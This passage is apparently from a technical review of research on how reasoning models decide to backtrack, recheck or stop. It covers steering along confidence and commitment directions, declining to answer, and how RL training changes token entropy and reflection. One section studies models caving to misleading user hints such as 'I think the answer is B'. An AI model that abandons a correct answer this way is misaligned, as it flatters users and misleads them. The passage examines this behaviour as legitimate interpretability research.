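Even a direction that affected only reflection would have to affect checks that correct errors differently from checks that repeat settled work. Vitenko tested whether a fixed direction can do this, using descriptions of the activations at 35 paragraph breaks in one trace, each followed by a doubt. Vitenko edited each description to predict that the solution would continue instead of predicting doubt, then rebuilt the activations from the original and edited versions and averaged the differences to get a single direction. Adding this direction at paragraph breaks cut Qwen3-1.7B's token use on GSM8K by 45.8% and lowered accuracy by 0.82 points. On MATH-500, token use fell by 31.3% and accuracy by 3.05 points. On competition problems, accuracy fell by 3 to 7 points in models with up to 235 billion parameters.

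The activations contained some information about which checks would be useful. A probe predicted whether the next paragraph would begin a check that turned a wrong answer into a right one, with an AUC of 0.84. But two attempts to steer selectively did not improve the balance between accuracy and length. Useful checks may be too rare for a probe of this quality to pick out reliably. If 2% of paragraphs begin a useful check, and a probe flags 40% of those and 5% of the rest, about one in seven flagged paragraphs will begin a useful check.

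Subtracting the "continue" direction produced more paragraphs of doubt, but adding a direction that Vitenko built by writing doubt into the descriptions did not. The opposite of "continue" in the activations is evidently not the same as the phrase "let me double-check".

Counts of doubt words can also be misleading after strong steering. On hard problems, the 1.7B model switched into Chinese in 37% of its responses, and the English word list misses any check written in Chinese.

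*Backtracking is Decorative*, a 2026 conference paper, reports that in several model families, removing the internal signal behind the decision to turn back cut backtracking roughly in half without changing accuracy. In the one model the researchers examined in detail, they could reproduce the part that makes this decision only by changing many directions at once, not by steering along a few. A single direction can therefore be used to control how often a model reflects without being what normally makes it reflect.

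## Does changing internal confidence change how much a model backtracks?

In the three 32-billion-parameter models that Stephen Cheng and colleagues tested, pushing activations towards high confidence made backtracking less likely and shortened the reasoning, while pushing them towards low confidence made backtracking more likely and lengthened the reasoning. It is less clear how much confidence controls backtracking without this intervention. The confidence a model states in an answer only weakly predicts whether it stops reasoning at that answer, and in experiments with misleading hints, changing a model's confidence had no consistent effect on whether it followed the hint.

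### Many proposals, few changes of answer

Reasoning models often return to an answer several times without changing it. Stephen Cheng and colleagues sampled traces from Olmo 3 32B Think, Qwen 3 32B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B on questions from AIME 2026, GSM8K, GPQA-Diamond, OMEGA-500 (a set of mathematics problems) and MMLU-Pro (a multiple-choice test with up to ten options). The models proposed an answer about eight times per trace, but about 87% of the traces contained only one distinct answer.

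In traces where the model proposed only one distinct answer, Olmo proposed it 8.6 times on average, Qwen 6.0 times and the distilled model 4.7 times. Olmo repeated its answer even on easy problems, averaging 8.6 proposals in single-answer traces on GSM8K, where it answers 95% of questions correctly, compared with 9.7 on AIME. The analysis includes only traces that reached an answer within 32,768 tokens, so the share of traces in which a model keeps changing its answer may be somewhat higher than reported.

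If the answer stays the same from the first proposal to the last, something other than a change of answer must determine when the model stops. The team hypothesized that the model becomes more confident as it rechecks its work and stops once it is confident enough.

### A direction for confidence and a direction for commitment

The team built two difference-in-means directions to test this. One, the confidence direction, points from proposals with low stated confidence towards those with high stated confidence. It is computed from activations at the end of the confidence question, just before the model gives its rating.

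The commitment direction is the average activation at final proposals minus the average at earlier ones, taken at the last token of each proposal, and doesn't involve ratings. In the trace about trees along a path, "So the answer is 8 trees" would be an earlier proposal and "So the answer is 9 trees" the final one.

Within each model, confidence directions from different datasets were very similar (cosine similarity of at least 0.85). The proposals also ranked in nearly the same order when the team replaced the original 0 to 9 rating scale with 1 to 100, or with "low", "medium" and "high". The direction is therefore unlikely to represent particular digits.

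To see what the directions represent, the team passed them through the part of the model that turns activations into words. In Olmo, the high end of the confidence direction gave words such as "flawless" and "perfected", and the low end gave "questionable" and "controversial". The high end of the commitment direction gave the first piece of the marker that closes the reasoning, and the low end gave "However" and "But". The confidence direction looks like an assessment of the answer, while the commitment direction looks more like a choice of what to write next. The high end of the commitment direction was harder to interpret in the other two models.

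### Steering at a single proposal

The team then added each direction to the activations at the last token of a proposal:

h′ = h + αrv

Here v is the direction scaled to length one, and r is the average length of the activations at that point in the network. An α of 1 therefore adds a vector as long as a typical activation, which is a strong intervention. The team measured the total probability that the next token would be a backtracking word such as "Wait" or "But". In a separate test, they added the directions at the end of the confidence question and measured the change in the rating.

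The table shows the results on 500 proposals, about half of them final. The first number in each cell is for a push towards low confidence or further reasoning (α = −1), and the second is for a push towards high confidence or commitment (α = 1).

| Model | Direction | Change in probability of a backtracking word | Change in stated confidence, 0–9 scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Confidence | +0.36 / −0.22 | −3.5 / +1.2 |
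| Olmo | Commitment | +0.26 / −0.30 | −0.5 / +0.6 |
| Qwen | Confidence | +0.42 / −0.22 | −3.3 / +1.0 |
| Qwen | Commitment | +0.40 / −0.24 | −0.6 / +0.6 |
| Distilled | Confidence | +0.40 / −0.34 | −5.2 / +0.9 |
| Distilled | Commitment | +0.43 / −0.38 | −0.3 / +0.3 |

The confidence direction changed the probability of backtracking about as much as the commitment direction did, although the team built it without any examples of backtracking. The commitment direction had little effect on stated confidence. Their effects on stated confidence look closer when the push is upwards because many ratings were already near the maximum of 9. Among proposals with low initial ratings, the confidence direction raised the rating by more than 2 points on average, and the commitment direction by less than 1.

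The two directions were nearly at right angles in the layers where steering worked best, with an average cosine similarity of 0.028 and a maximum of 0.122. A low cosine similarity in such large spaces is weak evidence that the directions represent different things, but their different effects on stated confidence also suggest this.

In Olmo, the push towards low confidence raised the probability of a backtracking word by 0.30 even at earlier proposals, where it was already high, and the push towards high confidence lowered it by 0.07 even at final proposals, where it was already low. This suggests that the pushes, though strong, did not simply disrupt the model, because disruption would tend to lower high probabilities and raise low ones whichever way the push went. Steering along random directions of the same length would have been a useful further control.

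For each model, the team tried directions from all five datasets, and the table shows only the one that worked best on the test proposals. Olmo's direction from GPQA-Diamond, for example, changed the probability of a backtracking word by only +0.12 and −0.11, about a third to a half as much as its direction from AIME.

The finding that the commitment direction doesn't affect stated confidence may also have a weakness. The team added the direction at the end of the confidence question, where the model is about to write a digit and has no real chance to backtrack. Adding it at the proposal and asking for a rating afterwards would be a fairer test of whether pushing the model towards stopping also makes it more confident.

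### Position in the trace and the next word

Stated confidence tends to rise during a trace, so the confidence direction might only represent how far along the trace is. On a scale where the first proposal in a trace is 0 and the last is 1, the high-confidence proposals came 0.27 later than the low-confidence ones on average. The team rebuilt the direction from proposals at similar positions, which reduced the gap to 0.05. The new direction kept 89% of the original's effect on backtracking, so position explains little of that effect.

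The team also tested whether the confidence question only reflects how likely a backtracking word was to follow the proposal. They built a direction from proposals with high and low probabilities of a backtracking word. It changed that probability more than either of the other directions did, but it changed stated confidence much less. Between the strongest pushes down and up, the rating moved by 0.4 to 1.1 points, compared with 4.3 to 6.1 for the confidence direction.

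The confidence direction therefore encodes more than a prediction of the next word, but that prediction could still be part of it. Repeating the steering after removing the confidence direction's overlap with the backtracking-word direction would show how much of the effect remains.

### Confident words and confident activations

The team also compared steering with rewriting the text. They took earlier proposals that the model had followed with a backtracking word, and either replaced each one with a confident sentence or added such a sentence after it. One confident sentence was "Therefore, my final answer is X", where X was the model's answer. The control was a neutral sentence, "So the answer is X".

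In the table, the first number in each cell is the change in the share of traces that ended their reasoning within 128 tokens, and the second is the change in the probability of a backtracking word. Both are in percentage points.

| Intervention | Olmo | Qwen | Distilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace with a confident sentence | +3.0 / +1.0 | +6.6 / +0.9 | +15.2 / −6.2 |
| Add a neutral sentence | +6.2 / +6.3 | +18.2 / −3.4 | +23.8 / −10.8 |
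| Add a confident sentence | +15.9 / −2.7 | +27.3 / −13.9 | +44.2 / −31.0 |
| Steer towards confidence at one token (α = 1) | +10.5 / −47.9 | +15.6 / −70.3 | +26.2 / −70.8 |

Steering prevented the backtracking word far more effectively than adding a confident sentence did, but the added sentence was better at ending the reasoning. In Qwen, steering cut the probability of a backtracking word by 70 percentage points, yet only 16% more of the traces ended soon afterwards. The model must often have kept reasoning without writing "Wait" or "But", as it also does after many unsteered proposals. Steering affected only one token, so the model could return to its usual behaviour at the next.

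Part of the added sentence's effect comes from repetition. The neutral sentence had about two-fifths to two-thirds as much effect on ending the reasoning as the confident ones. Models often state an answer twice in a row just before they stop, so a repeated answer may look like the end of a trace. The phrase "my final answer" expresses confidence, but it also indicates that the reasoning is over.

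In the opposite test, the team made final proposals sound uncertain, with sentences such as "Perhaps the answer is X". Replacing the original proposal with an uncertain one raised the probability of a backtracking word by 30 to 33 percentage points in all three models. Adding the uncertain sentence after the original proposal raised it by 36 points in Olmo, but only 12 in Qwen and 16 in the distilled model. Full-strength steering had a larger effect than either change.

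These results don't fully separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the model's internal confidence, because the model's own text is part of its input. A hedged sentence may lower the model's internal confidence, which may lead it to recheck. Measuring the activations along the confidence direction after each rewrite would show whether the wording changes internal confidence.

### Steering the rest of the trace

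To see whether the effect lasts beyond one word, the team let the models continue from a proposal and steered every new token. The table shows the average changes after earlier proposals, compared with unsteered continuations.

| Model | Towards high confidence | Towards low confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo | −1,906 tokens, −6.2 proposals | +3,472 tokens, +6.0 proposals |
| Qwen | −618 tokens, −2.0 proposals | +2,183 tokens, +4.9 proposals |
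| Distilled | −1,446 tokens, −4.4 proposals | +1,877 tokens, +3.3 proposals |
| Average | −1,323 tokens, −4.2 proposals | +2,511 tokens, +4.8 proposals |

Changing confidence therefore affects both which word the model writes next and how often it returns to an answer. After final proposals, where little reasoning remained, the average changes were only −107 and +370 tokens.

Accuracy changed by between −1.2 and +0.2 points in these experiments, but this probably understates the loss of accuracy. The team tried several strengths for each model and chose ones that changed length while keeping accuracy close to normal. The accuracy figures also include continuations from final proposals, where the answer could hardly change. If all the changes in correctness came from the earlier proposals, the effect there would be about twice as large.

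The usable range of α was narrow in some models. Qwen's results in the table come from α = 0.25. At 0.5 it lost 3.2 points of accuracy, and at 0.75 it lost 13.6 points and its traces became longer instead of shorter. Olmo lost only 0.6 points with a push of 0.75 towards high confidence, but a push of 0.5 towards low confidence lowered its accuracy by 5.2 points and added 11,672 tokens after earlier proposals.

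Steering along the commitment direction could also shorten or lengthen traces. Steering Olmo away from commitment added 9.5 proposals and 1,342 tokens, or about 140 tokens per extra proposal, while steering it towards low confidence added about 580 tokens per extra proposal. The figures for Qwen were about 125 and 440. Low confidence may lead these two models to do more work before they propose an answer again, while steering away from commitment mostly makes them repeat the answer. The distilled model did not show this difference, with about 670 and 570 tokens per extra proposal.

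Individual traces show how the wording changes. On an AIME problem whose answer is 107, Olmo without a push proposed 107 and immediately raised the possibility of a smaller number. With a push towards high confidence, it wrote "So I'll go with 107" and stopped. On a chemistry question, Qwen was about to settle on the correct option, but a push towards low confidence made it write that it might have identified the wrong compound.

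Higher confidence made the models more likely to keep wrong answers as well as right ones. The team looked at wrong proposals on questions that the same model had answered correctly at some point in its sampled traces. Without steering, 16% to 17% of continuations from these proposals ended with the right answer. Steering towards high confidence reduced this share to 11% in Olmo, 15% in Qwen and 14% in the distilled model. Steering towards low confidence raised it to 18% or 19%.

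Correct proposals showed the reverse pattern on questions that the model sometimes got wrong. With higher confidence, the share of continuations that ended in a wrong answer fell from 7% to 4% in Olmo and from 9% to 6% in the distilled model, and stayed at 12% in Qwen. These changes are small, and each comparison uses only 40 to 68 proposals, so they are suggestive at best. But they do explain how steering could change the amount of rechecking with little net effect on accuracy.

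### Steering from the start

In normal use, nobody knows in advance where a model will propose an answer, so the team also steered whole traces towards high confidence, at a lower strength (α = 0.1). In one version they started at the first token, and in another they started after the model had written 5,000 tokens. The table shows average changes over the five datasets, with accuracy in percentage points.

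| Model | From the first token: accuracy, length | After 5,000 tokens: accuracy, length |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo | −2.3, −15.2% | −0.7, −7.1% |
| Qwen | −0.4, −8.4% | +0.4, −3.0% |
| Distilled | −1.2, −20.0% | −0.7, −10.4% |

Steering from the first token reduced accuracy most on hard problems. Olmo's accuracy on AIME 2026 fell from 80.8% to 75.8%, and delaying the steering brought it back to 79.2%. But AIME has only 30 problems, and the 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from a loss of 13.3 points to a gain of 2.5. The evidence is stronger for Olmo's average loss over all five datasets (interval of 0.5 to 4.3 points) and for the distilled model's loss on OMEGA-500 (2.1 to 7.8 points).

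The team suggests that early steps shape the rest of a solution, so a model that becomes confident too soon may fail to reconsider an important choice. The delay may also help because it leaves less text to steer. Most GSM8K traces are shorter than 5,000 tokens, so they received little or no steering in the delayed version. Steering only the first 5,000 tokens would help separate these explanations.

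The delay did not help everywhere. On AIME, the distilled model's accuracy was 63.3% without steering, 60.8% with steering from the first token and 58.3% with delayed steering, though these differences could be due to chance. The shorter traces in this experiment are only indirect evidence about backtracking, because a model can also shorten its reasoning by leaving out other steps.

### Declining to answer

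In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested whether confidence controls a simpler decision, whether to answer a question. They gave models factual questions with four possible answers and a fifth option to decline. They had already measured the models' confidence on the same questions without the fifth option, so the chance to decline could not have affected it.

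Lower confidence went with more declining. In OpenAI's GPT-4o, the effect of confidence was about ten times as large as that of question difficulty or any other predictor. The team describes the decision with two quantities, the model's confidence C and a threshold T:

P(decline) = 1 / (1 + exp((C − T) / τ))

The number τ sets how gradual the change is around the threshold T. For GPT-4o, T was about 0.77 and τ about 0.2. At these values, a confidence of 0.5 gives a 79% chance of declining, and a confidence of 0.9 gives a 34% chance.

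A reasoning model might backtrack less often or stop sooner because it is more confident or because it requires less confidence. Either change can have the same effect on behavior. For example, raising confidence from 0.7 to 0.9 lowers the chance of declining from 59% to 34%, and so does lowering the threshold from 0.77 to 0.57. Stephen Cheng and colleagues' confidence direction also changed the model's ratings, so it probably acts at least partly on confidence. Their commitment direction changed backtracking but hardly changed the ratings, as expected if it acts more like a threshold.

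Kumaran and colleagues then steered Gemma 3 27B towards lower or higher confidence. The model declined 28.2% of the questions without steering, 66.5% with the strongest steering towards low confidence, and 7.0% with the strongest steering towards high confidence. The largest steering vector had only 6% of the norm of a typical activation at that layer, far weaker than the steering applied at single proposals in the backtracking study.

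Gemma's accuracy on the questions it answered was 59.2% when it declined most often and 53.7% when it declined least often. This implies that about half of the additional answers it gave when it declined less were right, compared with 25% for guessing. Gemma could therefore often correctly answer questions that it declined when steered towards low confidence.

A statistical analysis attributed 67.1% of the steering effect to changes in confidence and 26.2% to changes in the rule that turns confidence into a decision. This division is less informative than it looks because the team built the direction from the gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of declining, so it partly represents the decision. They also measured the change in confidence as the shift in probability from declining to answering, which is almost the same as the outcome. The backtracking study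 avoids this problem because it defines the confidence direction using the model's ratings, not its decisions to stop.

Confidence in this work is also more than one signal. In all four models the team analysed, stated confidence predicted whether the model declined to answer, even after the team accounted for confidence computed from the answer probabilities. It did so despite being worse than the computed confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones. A signal can therefore influence a model's decisions without being an especially accurate guide to whether the model is right.

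Instructions can change the threshold without any steering. When the team told models to decline below a given level of confidence, the models declined more often at higher levels, and their original confidence still affected whether they declined. Instructions that worked for GPT-4o had little effect on Gemma until the team rephrased them. Researchers could run a similar experiment on backtracking by telling a reasoning model how sure it must be before it stops, then testing whether a stricter requirement raises its latent confidence at the final proposal.

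### Making a model hesitate

Braun and colleagues instead changed confidence by steering Qwen3.5-27B along the U-Space directions, which they built from lists of words for doubt and certainty. At each of 23 layers, they added a vector whose length was a set fraction of the activation's length, from 0.03 to 0.17 in their examples. When they steered the activations for the question, the model hesitated over simple problems it normally answered directly.

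In another experiment, the model reasoned normally up to a chosen point, and then steering pushed its activations towards ambiguity for the next 50 tokens. The text before that point was identical with and without steering, so the hesitation that followed can't be due to a different start. This suggests that doubt introduced partway through a trace can affect what the model writes next.

The steering results from Braun and colleagues are weaker evidence about backtracking than the proposal experiments. They are individual examples, with no count of how often the model hesitated, rechecked its work or changed its answer. The steering directions also come from word lists, so steering might produce hesitant language without changing how the model assesses its answer. One way to check would be to switch off the steering after the steered passage and ask the model how confident it is.

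Steering strengths are also hard to compare across studies. Adding a vector with 0.09 of the activation's length is not necessarily a weaker intervention than using an α of 1, because 23 such additions could total about twice the activation's length if they all point roughly the same way.

### Giving way to misleading hints

Confidence does not control every decision about whether to keep an answer. In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) studied what happens when a prompt contains a misleading hint, such as "I think the answer is B" when B is wrong. They say a model caves if it answers correctly without the hint but switches to the suggested answer with it. In the steering tests, the models answered without writing out any reasoning.

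Less confident models caved somewhat more often. Confidence, measured as the gap between the correct answer and the next most likely option, predicted caving with an AUROC of 0.69. The team also built a direction from activations on high- and low-confidence questions, but the activations' position along it predicted caving with an average AUROC of only 0.53, close to chance.

Steering along this direction had no consistent effect on caving. In 13 combinations of model and layer, steering changed confidence while keeping accuracy high. Higher confidence went with less caving in 7 of these and more caving in 6. In the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-9b, steering changed confidence by up to 0.41 but the caving rate by at most 0.03.

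The base version of Gemma-2-9b was an exception. Raising its confidence from 0.21 to 0.33 lowered its caving rate from 0.70 to 0.55, so confidence may matter in some models. But steering along random directions or directions built from shuffled labels also changed caving, and in most comparisons it did so at least as much per unit change in confidence. The change in caving may therefore be partly a general effect of steering.

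A likely reason for the different result is that a hint changes the answer through a mechanism separate from confidence. Gupta and colleagues found that a few attention heads, the parts of an attention block that carry information between tokens, account for most of the switches to the hinted answer. In three models, resetting eight of these heads to their normal output reversed 69% to 92% of the switched answers. If these heads transfer the suggested letter directly, greater confidence in the original answer may do little to prevent the switch. Gupta and colleagues also measured how steering changed confidence on questions without the hint, and the change may not have carried over fully when the hint was present.

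When a model rechecks its own answer, no user is suggesting a different answer, as one does in the hint experiments. Still, those experiments show that changing confidence need not change a behaviour linked to it.

### How much the models rely on confidence without steering

In unsteered traces, stated confidence is only weakly related to whether a model stops. Across all models and datasets, Stephen Cheng and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.15 between the confidence rating and whether a proposal was the final one, and 0.22 when they compared proposals within the same trace. Because each trace has only one final proposal, even a perfect relationship would have given correlations of about 0.59 and 0.57. The entropy of the proposal sentence did not predict stopping any better than stated confidence did.

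Across proposals from different traces, the correlation was 0.21 when the model ended up correct but only 0.01 when it ended up wrong. Within traces that ended in a wrong answer, the correlation was 0.13, so the model's confidence tended to be slightly higher at the answer it kept than at its earlier proposals in the same trace.

In two of the models, latent confidence correlated with stopping more strongly than stated confidence did. On the 500 test proposals, the activation's position along the confidence direction had a correlation with stopping of 0.49 in Olmo and 0.64 in Qwen, compared with 0.33 and 0.26 for stated confidence. In incorrect traces, the correlations for latent confidence were still 0.36 and 0.58, while those for stated confidence were close to zero. These models' activations may therefore contain information about readiness to stop that doesn't appear in their ratings.

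But final proposals come last by definition, and the confidence direction still contains some information about position, which could explain part of these correlations. The team used the position-matched direction only for steering, so it is unclear how much of the correlations would remain if it were used to measure confidence too.

The distilled model showed no correlation between latent confidence and stopping, although steering affected it as strongly as the other two models. Its latent confidence did correlate negatively with the probability of a backtracking word (−0.46), so confidence must have been especially high at proposals where the model kept reasoning without a backtracking word. High confidence evidently made this model less likely to write "Wait", but not more likely to finish. The other two models were trained using reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, which the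 team suggests may strengthen the link between confidence and stopping.

Models also sometimes stop without being confident. Some traces ended with a remark that the model had already spent a lot of time on the problem and would go with its current answer. Here the length of the trace seems to matter more than confidence. In the threshold model, the threshold may fall as the trace gets longer, so a model can stop even if its confidence has not risen.

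Steering shows that moving a model's activations along the confidence direction changes its behavior, but not that natural changes along that direction are large enough to do the same. The single-token experiments added a vector as long as a typical activation, and much smaller natural variations might have little effect. A more realistic test would take two proposals of the same answer from one trace, one that the model rechecked and one after which it stopped, and swap only their components along the confidence direction. The resulting change in the probability of backtracking would show how much of the natural difference in backtracking between the two proposals comes from confidence.

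## How does training link uncertainty to reflection?

Base models' activations already contain a signal that precedes backtracking, but it causes backtracking only after reasoning training. Nobody has established whether this signal represents uncertainty. Reinforcement learning can make reflection more common while lowering token entropy, so reflection doesn't depend on high entropy. Most of the training experiments tested which updates improve scores, so they provide only indirect evidence about why a model reflects.

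### A backtracking direction in the base model

In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B with its base model, Llama-3.1-8B. The distilled model wrote traces for 300 prompts, and GPT-4o marked the sentences that backtracked. They ran both models over these traces and recorded layer-10 activations 13 to 8 tokens before each backtrack. This window usually covers the start of the preceding sentence, so the activations come from before any "Wait". They then subtracted the average over the whole dataset from these activations to get one direction for each model.

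Adding the base model's direction to the distilled model made it write "wait" and "hmm" more often, about as effectively as adding the distilled model's own direction. Neither direction made the base model backtrack. The two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, far higher than expected by chance. Ward and colleagues conclude that the base model already represents some concept relevant to backtracking, and that fine-tuning "repurposes" this representation by connecting it to the behaviour.

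The team checked two simpler explanations, that any disturbance makes the model backtrack and that the direction just raises the score of "wait". Random noise, the average activation, a larger version of the current activation, and directions for deduction and for restating the problem all had much smaller effects, although noise did produce some extra "wait"s. The base model's direction had no significant positive overlap with the output directions for "wait" or "but". Directions from later layers did raise the scores of these words, but they were less effective for steering.

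Some of the extra "wait"s probably didn't begin real backtracks. In the team's check, GPT-4o classified 63% of the keyword-flagged sentences as backtracking when there was no steering, but only 48% at the strongest steering setting.

The lack of effect in the base model is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the team counted words. Suppose the direction multiplies the odds of "wait" by ten in both models. If the word has a 2% probability in the distilled model, its probability rises to about 17%. If it has a 0.001% probability in the base model, its probability rises to only 0.01%, and the word still almost never appears. Comparing the change in the word's logit in the two models would show whether training created the connection or only made "wait" common enough for an existing connection to affect the counts.

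The direction explains only part of backtracking. It was active throughout the traces, including places where the model didn't backtrack, and some backtracks occurred without it. Ward and colleagues also investigated whether it represents uncertainty, but their results were inconclusive. The experiment is good evidence that a precursor of backtracking exists in one base model, but not that this precursor represents uncertainty.

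### Removing reflection features from distilled models

Baek and Tegmark (2025), in *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models*, looked for features that distillation adds. They trained crosscoders on the 1.5B, 7B and 14B distilled Qwen models and their base models, using DeepSeek-R1 traces and general text. The relative size of a feature's directions in a distilled model and its base shows which model uses the feature more. Most features had directions of about equal size in both. The features whose directions were largest in the distilled models relative to the base models included ones for self-reflection and for verifying a calculation.

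To test what these features do, Baek and Tegmark looked at places where the text contained "Wait". They took features that were often active there and larger in the distilled model, and set them to zero. The logit of "Wait" fell markedly in the distilled model but hardly changed in the base model. They also tried to steer the base model into correcting itself more often, but failed.

The way Baek and Tegmark selected the features accounts for some of this contrast. If a feature's direction is three times as large in the distilled model as in the other, setting the feature to zero changes the distilled model's activations three times as much. A fairer test would remove features of equal size in both models, or scale the changes to match. Baek and Tegmark show the result only as a histogram, so it is hard to tell how much of the gap the selection method could explain.

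The two studies could both be right, although they seem to disagree about whether distillation reuses old representations or creates new ones. The base model may already have a signal early in the network, and training may add features later in the network that turn this signal into "Wait". Ward and colleagues' finding that only later directions raise the score of "wait" fits this account.

### How an update changes entropy

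Reinforcement learning changes token entropy even when the reward depends only on the final answer. In GRPO, the method DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, the model makes a group of attempts at the same problem. Every token in an attempt receives the same advantage A, which is the attempt's reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes the sampled tokens more likely if A is positive and less likely if it is negative.

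Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, derived how one such update changes the entropy at a token's position. (They are a different team from the one behind *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*.) If k is the sampled token and α is the size of the update, then approximately

ΔH = −α(Sₖ − Σ pᵢSᵢ), where Sᵢ = pᵢ(H + ln pᵢ)

Suppose that after the model proposes an answer, the next word is "So" with probability 0.7, "Wait" with 0.2 and "But" with 0.1. The entropy is 0.80 nats. The values of S for the three words are 0.31, −0.16 and −0.15, and their probability-weighted average is 0.17. With α = 0.1, which is far larger than in real training, reinforcing "Wait" raises entropy by about 0.033 nats, and reinforcing "So" lowers it by about 0.014 nats.

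The effect reverses once "Wait" is common. If "Wait" and "So" are the only options, raising the probability of "Wait" from 0.1 to 0.5 increases entropy from 0.33 to 0.69 nats, and raising it to 0.9 brings entropy back to 0.33. The entropy at a "Wait" therefore depends partly on how strongly training has reinforced the word in similar places. High entropy there could mean that the model has only partly learned to check its work, regardless of how confident it is in the answer.

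Entropy often falls sharply during reinforcement learning. Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026), who derived the same formula in *Entropy Polarity in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, attribute this partly to models sampling likely tokens more often than unlikely ones. But frequency alone can't explain the fall. In the example, "So" comes up most often, but the rarer words raise entropy by more than "So" lowers it, and the changes cancel out on average if every token has the same advantage. Entropy falls systematically only if likely tokens earn higher advantages than unlikely ones.

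Zhang, Fu and colleagues found that the formula's predictions closely matched measured entropy changes. They then trained models using only the updates that raise entropy, which kept entropy up but weakened learning. When they used only the updates that lower entropy, reward rose early but entropy then fell rapidly. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found only weak correlations for a related prediction, possibly because the theory assumes a simpler optimizer than the one used in practice.

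### Training only on high-entropy tokens

After identifying forking tokens, Wang and colleagues tested whether learning depends on them. They trained Qwen3 base models on mathematics problems with a variant of GRPO. One version updated the model on every token, and another only on the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy in each batch. Each cell in the table lists the result for all tokens first, then the result for the top 20%.

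| Base model | Accuracy, AIME 2024 | Accuracy, AIME 2025 | Average accuracy, six benchmarks | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 33.3% / 34.6% | 25.4% / 26.3% | 53.7% / 54.2% | 4,022 / 5,508 |
| Qwen3-14B | 45.2% / 50.4% | 38.1% / 42.9% | 61.4% / 64.4% | 4,752 / 7,628 |
| Qwen3-32B | 55.8% / 63.5% | 45.6% / 56.7% | 66.6% / 70.7% | 5,849 / 7,227 |

Training on 20% of the tokens worked about as well as training on all of them for the 8B model, and better for the larger models. Training the 8B model on only the other 80% clearly reduced its performance. Using the top 10% or 50% instead made little difference to the 8B model, but the 14B and 32B models did slightly worse with 10% than with 20%.

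Part of this result follows from how the updates are calculated. Reinforcing a sampled token raises its logit in proportion to 1 − p, where p is its probability. A token with a probability of 0.99 gets a fiftieth of the increase that a token with a probability of 0.5 gets. Most low-entropy tokens therefore contribute little to learning, so leaving them out removes a smaller share of the learning than of the tokens. The exceptions are the unlikely tokens that the model occasionally samples at predictable positions. These produce large updates, and leaving them out may be one reason the larger models improved.

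The experiment doesn't isolate reflection, because the high-entropy tokens include many words that don't open a reflection, such as "since" and "suppose". The longer responses may contain more checks, more calculation or both. Training on the same high-entropy tokens except those that open a reflection would show how much of the benefit depends on learning when to reflect.

Wang and colleagues also found that the positions where the model was most uncertain stayed mostly the same after training. They ran the Qwen3-14B base model over responses from its trained version and compared the fifth of positions with the highest entropy in each model. About 87% were the same, compared with 20% expected by chance. If reflections tend to occur at uncertain positions, that pattern may come largely from the base model. But much of the overlap could come from ordinary features of language, since the first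 word of a sentence is hard for almost any model to predict.

### Adding entropy to the advantage

Daixuan Cheng and colleagues kept every token but gave uncertain ones a bonus. They added this term to each token's advantage A:

ψ = min(αH, |A| / κ)

H is the token's entropy. The paper sets κ to 2, and α to 0.4 for GRPO and 0.1 for PPO, a related method. The table shows the adjusted advantage A + ψ for two tokens under the GRPO setting.

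| Token entropy | Successful attempt (A = 1) | Failed attempt (A = −1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 nats | 1.02 | −0.98 |
| 1.5 nats | 1.50 | −0.50 |

For the uncertain token, αH would be 0.6, but the cap limits the bonus to 0.5. The bonus makes training reinforce uncertain choices more strongly when an attempt succeeds and penalise them less when it fails, while the cap prevents it from turning a penalty into a reward. The method treats H as a constant during the update, so it doesn't directly push entropy up. Entropy regularization, a standard technique, directly encourages higher entropy by adding it to the training objective.

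With GRPO on Qwen2.5-Base-7B, the bonus raised average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks from 33.4% to 35.2%, while entropy regularization reached 34.3%. Responses became longer. Reflective sentences became much more frequent than with ordinary GRPO, and their entropy was much lower.

The increase in reflection as entropy falls is hard to reconcile with the idea that models reflect because they are uncertain about the next word. Training seems to have made reflection routine, where before it was an uncertain choice. Daixuan Cheng and colleagues attribute the fall in entropy to larger updates, which make the chosen token more likely and so sharpen the distribution. By Wang, Xie and colleagues' formula, this holds for tokens that are already likely, but reinforcing an unlikely token raises entropy at first.

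Entropy also dropped in non-reflective sentences. After 2,000 training steps, it averaged 0.17 with the bonus and 0.34 without it. Reflective sentences could therefore still have higher entropy than the other sentences in the same trace. The team measured only next-word entropy, so the model's doubt about its answers may not have changed.

Training can also teach a model to use the words of reflection without reasoning. Daixuan Cheng and colleagues describe an earlier attempt to reward models for using reasoning-like words, in which the model just repeated those words.

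### Rewarding a fall in entropy

Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ETR*, trained models to become more certain as they reason. Their method, Entropy Trend Reward, splits a response at blank lines and computes the average entropy Hₜ of each step. It then keeps a running total of the falls in entropy, in which older falls gradually fade:

Sₜ = 0.9Sₜ₋₁ + (Hₜ₋₁ − Hₜ), with S₁ = 0

The entropy reward R is the sum of Sₜ over all t. A wrong answer receives a reward of −1 and a correct one receives 1 + λR, where λ is the weight on R.

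Suppose one response has step entropies of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2, and another has 0.8, 1.0 and 0.2. Entropy falls by 0.6 overall in both, but the reward R is 0.96 for the first and 0.42 for the second. A temporary rise in uncertainty lowers the reward even though it is resolved by the end.

Xiong and colleagues present this as a reward for a steady decline over the whole response. Rearranging the sum gives a different picture for long responses:

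R = cH₁ − (H_T + 0.9H_T₋₁ + 0.81H_T₋₂ + …)

H_T is the entropy of the last step, the series runs back to the second step, and c approaches 10 as the response gets longer. In a response of 100 steps, the last 22 carry 90% of the total weight on steps after the first. The reward is therefore higher when the first step is uncertain and the ending is predictable. An uncertain recheck lowers the reward much more near the end than in the middle of a long response, where it has little effect.

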